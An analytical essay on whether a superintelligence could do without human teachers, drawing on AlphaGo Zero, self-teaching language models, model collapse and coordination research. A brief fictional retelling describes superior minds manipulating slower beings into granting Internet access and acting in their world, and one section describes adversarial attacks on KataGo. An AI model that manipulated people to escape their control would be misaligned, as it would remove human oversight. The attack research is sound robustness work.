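People who think a superintelligence would have no use for human teachers rarely set out all their reasons in one place. Together, the reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. A superintelligence would already have absorbed everything people have written down.
2. It could find out the rest through its own experiments.
3. Its copies could criticise its work and try different approaches.
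4. Whatever people could still add would be too little, or would come too slowly, to be worth having.

The last premise would be enough by itself, because there is no point in consulting a source that isn't worth the trouble. The other premises mainly support it, but they don't prove it, since an AI that could find something out by experiment might still save time by asking someone.

### The written record

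Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write that developers have used most of the human data that could still improve a strong AI system, or soon will. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. They think the knowledge that AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearing a limit. Human data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies because nobody has written them down yet.

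Every current language model has learned from humans, since each one began by learning to predict human writing. Even AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that Silver and Sutton offer as an early example of learning from experience, started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more. The argument that a superintelligence would need no human teachers therefore depends on the claim that it would have nothing further to learn from humans, even if it had already learned a great deal from them.

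An AI might also learn things from the written record that no writer knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe ways this could happen in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could learn general reasoning skills from people and then use them faster and with fewer mistakes. It could also learn by predicting what people will write about things they don't understand themselves. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws of their motion. An AI trained to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal would do better if it worked out how planets move, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it could do that.

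Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that human data limits an AI less than its design and computing power do. When they drafted the page in early 2025, they thought language models were "not quite there yet", but according to a later note, AIs have since begun to do new mathematics.

The better an AI gets at predicting Brahe's journal, the less it learns from each new entry. If it could predict the position of Mars perfectly, it would learn nothing from reading Brahe's record of it. But in November 1572 Brahe saw a bright new star where he had never seen one before. Nobody could have predicted it from his earlier notes, so someone had to observe it. At any time, the written record is missing whatever hasn't happened yet and whatever people saw but never wrote down.

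### How much a strong reasoner gets from a few observations

A superintelligence would therefore have to observe the world, but it might not need to observe much. In 2008 Yudkowsky published a short story about a message from aliens to illustrate how much a strong reasoner could infer from very little evidence.

In the story, people stand for a superintelligent AI and aliens stand for us. The people have an average IQ of 140 on our scale. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, and over about a month and a half the changes spell out some four million binary digits. Scientists work out that the digits may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, with some of the objects slightly moved, and physicists start to derive the laws of that other universe. By the fifth picture they can predict roughly what they will see.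 Millennia later people realise that some of the objects are aliens trying to teach them the word "rock". The aliens think extremely slowly and aren't very bright. People talk them into providing Internet access, and within three alien days the people have built machines in the aliens' world.

Yudkowsky argues that human scientists waste nearly all of their evidence. On average, one binary digit can at most halve the possibilities, so 20 well-chosen binary digits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. Four million could pick out one from a number of possibilities that takes more than a million decimal digits to write. He thinks a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis.

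The apple is a favourable example because the basic laws of physics are fairly simple, as Yudkowsky points out, and every falling object obeys them. One reader of the story objected that a video of a falling rock couldn't reveal human psychology, since the two are unrelated. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's own account of the limits, in which no reasoner, however clever, can learn about a quantity from an observation uncorrelated with it.

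A superintelligence would apply the same powers of inference to whatever people said. Suppose a weaker reasoner rules out a quarter of the remaining possibilities with each remark it hears, and a stronger one rules out half. Starting from a million possibilities, the stronger reasoner needs about 20 remarks to narrow them to one, and the weaker one needs about 48. Yudkowsky's premise supports both sides, because the stronger reasoner learns more from each remark but runs out of things to learn from the speaker sooner.

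Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans, who are the more intelligent side, learn a great deal from the aliens' records and behaviour without the aliens ever finding out. They have no use for the lesson about the rock, but once they can read the aliens' physics papers, they get far more out of the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. They also study the aliens' psychology closely enough to manipulate them.

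### What thinking can't supply

Suppose a blurred photograph shows the number plate of a car, and the last digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. Software could sharpen the picture until it showed a crisp 8, but the 8 would be wrong half the time, because the photograph doesn't contain the answer. A list of registered cars might identify the digit, but the list would be new evidence.

This is an example of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *W* be the fact in question, *X* the evidence, and *Y* anything that someone computes from the evidence. Then

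*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*)

which means that the result of the computation can't carry more information about the fact than the evidence did. It makes no difference how clever the computation is. In the earlier notation, anything a superintelligence computes from what it already knows, *K*, adds nothing about the truth, *T*, so *I*(*T*; *Y* | *K*) = 0. If its knowledge leaves open whether a particular woman took her tablets this morning, it can't settle the question by thinking harder. It has to look or ask.

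Taken literally, however, the inequality also implies that nobody learns anything by doing mathematics. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a paradox and trace it to the assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, an encrypted letter is as informative as one in plain text. Real learners have limited computing power, so computation can make information usable to them, as deciphering the letter does.

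One example comes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A reader who wants to predict the murderer's name before a mystery novel reveals it has to work it out from the clues. A reader who succeeds has learned something new, even though all the evidence was already on the page. The author may never have made the same inference, since she could have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards. An AI that learns from human writing could likewise pick up skills that the writers never used.

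Finzi and colleagues call their measure of learnable structure epiplexity. To calculate it, they consider every program *P* that can predict some data *X* within a time limit *T* (which here means computing time, not the truth). They add the length of each program, |*P*|, to the average number of binary digits needed to correct its predictions, and choose the program with the lowest total, *P*\*:

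*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*|  and  *H*ₜ(*X*) = E[log 1/*P*\*(*X*)]

The first quantity is called epiplexity, and the second is the part of the data that still looks random to the learner. A learner with more computing time may divide the same data differently.

Researchers tested whether computation alone could produce structure by training language models on rows of 64 cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The models had to predict each row 48 steps later, under three rules that were equally simple to write down. They learned everything about the first rule almost at once. They made no progress on the second, which produced patterns that were effectively random for them. On the third, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure. Computation can therefore give a limited learner something new to learn, but it doesn't always.

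A superintelligence couldn't learn everything this way. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a learner finds may be irrelevant to its task. From the rates at which current models improve, they also estimate that the amount of structure a learner can find in a fixed set of data levels off as its computing power grows. More data raises this limit, but less than proportionally. If one constant in their formula were 0.3, for instance, ten times as much data would raise the limit about fivefold. No amount of computation would recover the last digit of the number plate. A superintelligence might work out much mathematics that people haven't found, but it would need new observations to settle anything its evidence left open.

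### Learning by experiment

Silver and Sutton similarly write that without data from the real world, current AI will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas, and an AI would have to do the same.

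They also want AI systems to learn from results instead of human ratings. An AI scored on what happens to people's sleep and heart rates can discover health advice that is better than an expert can recognise. It can't do this if the expert rates its advice before anyone follows it.

Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, people would stop marking the AI's work but would still be among the things it learned from. Their examples of useful signals include whether someone enjoyed a cake and how much a headache hurts. In a footnote, they say that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and that experience includes people.

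Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and four of its new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel in a WIRED interview, which the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco covered in *Quem é David Silver*. He said human data had provided an incredible shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves were more like a renewable source. The comparison fits the existing stock of text better than it fits living people,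 who keep producing more text.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 (Nichols 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). The month before, he argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The new mathematics mentioned in *If Anyone Builds It* counts against the broadest version of this claim, though computers can check many answers in mathematics.

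Sutton and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, also defend what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the page for a podcast interview with them, summarises it as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If that is right, a superintelligence would never run out of things to learn, and eight billion people would be among the more complicated parts of its world. But the hypothesis doesn't single people out, and the AI might find oceans or other AIs more worth studying.

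Experiments also take time. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug needs lengthy trials, however well an AI designed it, and they think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, found a related problem in research on how people become experts. People need practice and feedback on whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters get quick, clear feedback and become very good. Parole officers and intelligence analysts often never learn whether a judgement was correct, and in some such fields, experienced people do little better than novices.

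Sotala argues that an AI would also have to learn the regularities of a field, because it couldn't calculate every possibility. A superintelligence could read the results of an experiment far faster than we can, but where results take years to arrive, it would have to wait for them too. It might learn sooner from people who have already seen such results, though experience teaches people little where feedback is poor. Even then, they might remember particular cases that the AI knew nothing about.

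Some things may be impossible to predict even with good feedback. Sotala discusses the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that uncertainty about the future grows so quickly that it limits how useful intelligence can be. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days.

Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are anywhere near it. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best volunteers had an average error of 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, although most of them had no expertise in the subjects. Sotala and Lawrence could both be right,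 because a superintelligence might predict far better than any person and still have to keep checking what happened, including what people had done.

### Criticism from copies

An AI can copy itself, and the copies could check one another's work around the clock, though they may share the original's blind spots. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AIs to be interested mostly in one another.

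Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong. If these mistakes are all random, three copies that each answer separately and take a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all come from a false belief that every copy shares, the vote will still be wrong 10% of the time. If half the mistakes are of each kind, adding copies can't bring the error rate below 5%.

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem and a simulation that seem to show that variety can matter more than ability. In the simulation, agents search for high numbers among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each agent can look only a few fixed distances ahead, such as 2, 5 and 9 places. It moves whenever it sees a higher number. When it can't see one, it stops and another agent takes over from the same spot. On average, ten agents chosen at random reached higher numbers than the ten that had done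 best alone. The best agents looked similar distances ahead, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

The theorem describes an extreme version of this. If the pool of agents is large enough, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type, which sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer. A large enough random group will include every type. Hong and Page assume that wherever one type gets stuck, some other type can improve on its answer, so the random group always reaches the best one.

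The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial, because a group can't get stuck if someone in it can always make the next improvement. She also argued that the simulation demonstrated the already well-known advantages of randomness, and that neither result supported conclusions about groups of people. Her criticism seems right, and the simulation is also a poor model of most real problems. On a circle of random numbers, knowing one number doesn't help predict the next, so no agent can do better by understanding the problem.

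But even the trivial part of the theorem matters here, because a self-sufficient AI would start with a group of identical copies, which would all get stuck at the same step. The theorem doesn't prove that anyone else knows how to get past that step, or that those who do are human. A superintelligence could also train its copies on different problems or design new AIs that think differently, and those AIs might get past it.

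People may also be less varied critics than they seem. An AI that learned from human writing will have picked up some human mistakes, and human critics would probably miss the same ones. These critics would be most useful for catching errors that came from how the AI was built, since they are least likely to share those.

### Too little and too slow

In Yudkowsky's story, half a billion years pass for the people while three days pass for the aliens. A superintelligence that thought this much faster than us would wait the equivalent of about 19,000 years for a ten-second reply, which seems like a decisive reason not to ask us.

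A superintelligence that thought much faster than people could do other things while it waited for a human's reply, so the delay would matter only to decisions that depended on the reply. Everything else in the physical world would also seem slow to it, including its own experiments. If it wanted to know whether a new tablet made a patient dizzy, asking the patient and waiting ten seconds for an answer might be the quickest way to find out.

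Her yes or no would contain at most one bit of information but, like the villager's word about the poisoned well, it could matter a lot, because it might help decide whether a million other people took the tablet.

The objection that people would add too little is much stronger when applied to human advice, because a human reviewer would seldom catch a mistake that several differently designed AIs had missed. But a dizzy patient is reporting what she feels, not checking the AI's work, and she doesn't need to be clever to know that the room is spinning. An AI with sensors in her inner ear might not have to ask her, but someone would first have to implant them.

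## Systems that learned without human examples, and what they missed

A few AI systems, none of them superintelligent, have taught themselves a subject without human examples, so part of the case for a self-sufficient superintelligence is based on evidence. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules.

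### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search uses the network to look ahead. Training goes like this:

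1. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.
3. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves in proportion to how often the simulations tried them, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most-tried move.
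4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network then plays the next 25,000 training games.

At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total of *Q*, the move's average value so far, and a bonus *U*:

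*U* = *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how many times the search has passed through the position, *n* is how many times it has tried this move, and *c* is a constant. If the search has passed through a position 100 times without trying a move that the network gives a 20% probability, the bonus for that move is 2*c*. After nine tries the bonus would be only 0.2*c*, so whether the search kept choosing the move would depend mostly on the move's results.

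The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small penalty that keeps the network's settings from growing too large,

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is the actual winner and *π* is the share of simulations that went to each move. This works because the network with search is a much stronger player than the network alone. In DeepMind's tests the full program had a rating of 5,185 and the bare network 3,055, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network learns to produce in one step what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The search then starts from a better network and finds better moves still.

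The rules of Go determine which moves win. A system given the rules therefore has all the information it needs, and the data processing inequality doesn't prevent it from learning the game by computation alone.

### Better at Go, worse at predicting people

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games and trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The two programs also differed in design, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of human data.

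AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the smaller network to predict human moves in games from an online server. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the self-taught network of the same size predicted 49.0%. The imitator was the stronger player early on, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. (The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, according to the results table, though a sentence in the manuscript claims the reverse.)

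A network that learns to predict professional Go players has to learn their habits and mistakes as well as their good moves. It had information about the players that the self-taught network lacked, but that information had no value for a program whose only job was to win against strong play. It might be useful to a program that coaches professionals.

AlphaGo Zero confirmed much of what people knew about Go by rediscovering it. It found several of the corner sequences that professionals play, and after 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was common among humans. It later switched to a variation that no professional was known to use. Human beginners learn almost at once about ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a growing line of stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

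People still supplied a good deal. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, including a scoring method that works even for unfinished positions, unlike the scoring used in human play. Its designers built in the fact that rotating the board doesn't change what a Go position means, and they borrowed the network's architecture from image recognition.

The program also needed an enormous number of games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe it as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, which it did by playing about nineteen games a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. People therefore learn far more from each game than the program did, though this hardly matters where games are easy to generate.

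### Language models that practise on their own

There is no rulebook for judging whether a sentence is good, but in some subjects a computer can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero. It started with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score for the result. The model tried each mathematics or programming problem several times without being shown a worked solution, and training made the kinds of answer that turned out correct more likely.

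R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its written reasoning grew longer, and the model started going back to check earlier steps. Its training rewarded correct answers but not readability, and the reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore first trained the model on thousands of readable examples.

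R1-Zero still needed people to provide problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) worry that such problems will run short, and that a superintelligent system might learn little from tasks set by people. In their method, one language model sets the problems and solves them.

All the problems concern short computer programs. For a program that doubles a number, the model might have to predict the output for the input 4, find an input that produces 8, or write the program after seeing that 1 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 8. The system runs the program to get the correct answer or check a proposed one. When the model sets a problem, it gets no reward if it always or never solves it. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves once in eight tries earns 0.875 and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. This formula gives the highest reward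 to problems the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours problems of moderate difficulty.

The process started from a single example program, which returned whatever input it received. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, however, several models trained on human problems did better, including one that scored 45.8 compared with the self-taught model's 39.1. When Zhao and colleagues tried another base model, Llama 3.1, training on problems it made itself raised its score by 3.2 points, and training on human problems raised it by 4.5.

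Larger models gained more from teaching themselves. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Similarly, the bigger Qwen students gained more from a weak teacher. The self-teaching result supports the objection that a more capable learner is better at learning from every source, including its own practice.

Despite its name, *Absolute Zero* depended on people. Its base models were trained on trillions of words, mostly written by people. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of problem, and human programmers had written Python, the language used to check the answers.

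### The 2026 successors

*SPADE* (2026) places self-play methods for language models on a range from little outside data to a lot, with *Absolute Zero* at the data-free end. This counts only data added after the base model is trained. *G-Zero* (2026) removes the outside checker too. One part of its system writes a hard question and a hint, and another answers the question with and without the hint. Training then makes the model favour the kind of answer it gave with the hint. This extends self-teaching to open-ended writing, which no computer can mark as right or wrong, but it leaves nothing outside the system to correct a false belief behind both the hint and the answer.

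The most radical successor, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), does without the base model trained on human data. It starts with two small models, a generator and a learner, whose settings are random. The generator writes programs in a tiny computer language, and the learner tries to predict what the programs print, one symbol at a time. If the generator were rewarded for difficulty, it could print random symbols, which are impossible to predict and teach the learner nothing. Its reward is therefore higher when its output would change the learner in ways that fit what the learner has recently been able to learn.

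The researchers then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as self-play used more computing power. It could also learn a new task from examples, and began adding numbers correctly after about eight sums. By round 512, the generator was writing programs for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), which random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to produce.

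Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a model learns from ordinary data. One is universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, which turns up in almost any kind of data. The other is contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world. They propose that a model's prediction error *L* follows

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*ᶜ^β + *C*/*D*ᵘ^γ

where *N* is the model's size, *D*ᶜ the amount of contingent information it has, *D*ᵘ the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase only *D*ᵘ. The term with *D*ᶜ stays where it is however long training lasts, and Cowsik and colleagues write that facts about a particular world must come from interaction with it.

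The formula is a proposal, and the models were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers also used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, and chose the generator's reward after trying several others. A model trained on artificial grammars designed by people predicted text and code better, but images and sound worse. Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence so far that a learner can acquire some of what it usually learns from human writing without using any. If the formula is roughly right, a superintelligence could learn patterns of reasoning without people, even if it still needed to get facts from the world.

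### Does practice add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers dispute whether models like R1-Zero learn anything new from practice. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the lines of reasoning a model produces after such training are ones its base model could already produce. They let each model try a problem repeatedly and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

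Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the rest. Training raises that chance to 90% on 60 of the 80 but leaves the model unable to solve the other 20. This makes the model far more useful, since its average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 4 to 54. But it can now solve fewer problems, so its score with 256 attempts at each falls from 80 to 60.

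Yue and colleagues found that models did acquire new patterns of reasoning through distillation, training on the output of another, usually stronger, model. This suggests that a teacher can add something that practice alone doesn't. However, the teachers were AIs, and a superintelligence would have no stronger teacher, human or otherwise. People could help it in this way only if they had useful ways of reasoning that it hadn't already learned from their writing.

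Several replies dispute the finding. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported in 2025 that it solved some puzzles that the base model failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answers. They found that base models often reached correct answers by faulty reasoning, so counting correct answers alone had exaggerated what those models could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

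The dispute depends partly on what counts as an ability the model already had. Before its first game, AlphaGo Zero gave some probability to every legal move, so it could have played any of its later brilliant games from the start. It still learned a great deal, because the chance of playing such a game by luck was negligible. The useful question is whether a base model would produce a solution in a feasible number of attempts, and the answer seems to vary by task. Language models have begun to do new mathematics, but that doesn't settle how much of the ability came from practice and how much from reading.

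### When a model trains on its own writing

Another line of research seems to show that AI systems need a continuing supply of human text. In experiments that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, each generation of a language model trained on text written by the previous one. The text got steadily worse, an effect the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

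When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain village, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn that the village exists. Errors also build up, because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as well as its facts.

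The worst results came when each generation's text replaced the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then studied what happens if each generation adds its text to all the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while accumulating the data keeps the error from exceeding about 1.64 times its starting value (the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). The language models and image generators in their experiments also avoided collapse when the original data stayed in.

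A reliable check on the output can also prevent collapse. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed this by discarding a model's wrong answers before training on the rest. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game.

Model collapse is weak evidence that a superintelligence would need living people, because such a system could keep the human texts it already had and safely learn from its own work in subjects where answers can be reliably checked. But if a model never saw new human writing, its knowledge of how people talk would slowly become outdated.

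### The Go programs that lost to beginners' tactics

Self-play can leave a serious blind spot even when a subject's rules are clear. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. KataGo was trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's network to see how KataGo would reply. The second program won 97% of its games against KataGo's 2022 network, although it played Go so badly overall that amateurs could beat it.

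The weakness is that KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones that forms a ring is safe. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger in time, but KataGo loses the whole ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

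*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions he had written by hand to show the attack. He added more positions as Go players online found new versions of it. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's developer suspected the original kind evaluated groups too locally to handle large rings.

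The supplied positions helped KataGo against the attack they showed. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But each time, the researchers could train a new attacker.

| Program under attack | Repair | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
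| KataGo, May 2023 | Supplied positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More supplied positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring trick. Their rings varied in size and shape, but this matters little to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness: the December 2023 network gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker that exploited this won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

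Attacks did become harder. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81% of its games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. But none of the repairs made a program safe from attackers trained specifically to beat it, and training an attacker typically took only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program. The newest network tested was KataGo's from May 2024, and later networks may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks, or training against a varied group of opponents, might solve the problem.

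The researchers think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of thinking may never meet positions that both sides misjudge. This problem of identical copies sharing blind spots appeared here in a program that beats every professional in ordinary play. But the researchers can't rule out that the weakness is common to neural networks in general, since image classifiers and language models that learned from human data also fail on inputs designed to fool them.

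So people had knowledge that a superhuman program lacked, and adding it improved the program. But a computer program had found the weakness first, and people then understood the idea well enough to use it and explain it to beginners. They could recognize many different rings as the same trick, which KataGo couldn't. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at this than KataGo, which can only play Go, and it could train attackers against itself. It would have to look for its own mistakes deliberately, because a perfect record against its own copies wouldn't show that it made none.

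### How much of life is like Go?

Self-teaching has worked best where the rules are clear, trials take little time or computing power, and a reliable score shows which trials succeeded. Mathematics meets these conditions once someone has stated a problem precisely enough for a computer to check the proof, though the check doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving. Programming meets them in part. A computer can run tests in seconds, but a program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted.

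The experimental sciences meet these conditions less often. Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would help with protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold did make a famous advance on that problem, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Simulating the physics of folding took too much computation for the system to learn by playing against itself, so it needed the measurements. Those came from instruments, and a superintelligence with its own laboratories could make more of them without asking humans.

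Simulators can make it practical to run many trials in other fields, and engineers use them to test wings before building any. But the score is only as accurate as the simulator. An AI that trained on millions of simulated flights would learn to exploit any error in the simulated air, just as Go attackers exploited KataGo's errors about rings. Someone or something would have to test a real wing to discover the error.

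Most practical decisions are even less like Go. A school that changes how it teaches reading may wait years to see the effect, and a city can't rebuild its centre a million times to compare the results. Silver and Sutton's hope that AI will learn from results in the world depends on finding trials and scores for such cases. A superintelligence might manage with far fewer trials than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero needed, but doing without a score would be harder. There are no rules, like those that decide the winner in Go, for determining whether a prison sentence was fair or a new town square is a pleasant place to sit.

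## Knowledge that only people can supply

Whether a new town square is a pleasant place to sit depends on who sits there, so an AI that wanted to know would have to find out from people. It might also have to learn from them the conventions they follow when they act together, what they want, the skills and local facts nobody has written down, and what their experiences are like. But people may not be the only source of all this knowledge, and some minds would have no use for it.

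### Conventions

Drivers keep left in Japan and right in Germany. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so a newcomer could know everything about cars and still be unable to deduce which side to use. The newcomer lacks only one bit of information, and can get it by glancing at the traffic but not by reasoning.

Self-play runs into this problem when the other player is a partner. In a competitive game, a program that correctly plans for its opponent's best reply does at least as well if the opponent replies differently. In a cooperative game, it can do worse. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the program picks a move that earns it 3 points against the best reply, but the person blunders and the program gets 7. In the cooperative one, it picks a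 move that earns both players 8 points if the person makes the best reply, but the person makes a different one and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and each soup earns them 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a simple imitator on half of them. One program then learned by playing with a copy of itself, another by playing with a population of AI partners, and a third mainly by playing with the imitator.

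The programs trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves, but much worse with a second imitator, which was trained on the other half of the recordings. In one kitchen, they kept walking around the counter in a particular direction and bumping into their partner until the partner gave way. In another, the self-play program used only the top pot and waited beside it while its partner filled the bottom one.

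Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three programs. The program trained with the imitator scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues guess that real people worked out the other programs' habits and adjusted to them, which the imitator couldn't do.

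*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that in cooperative games, a program trained by self-play can fail with human partners even if it has unlimited computing power, because there may be endlessly many ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. For example, a program that developed a language by talking to itself would almost certainly not arrive at English.

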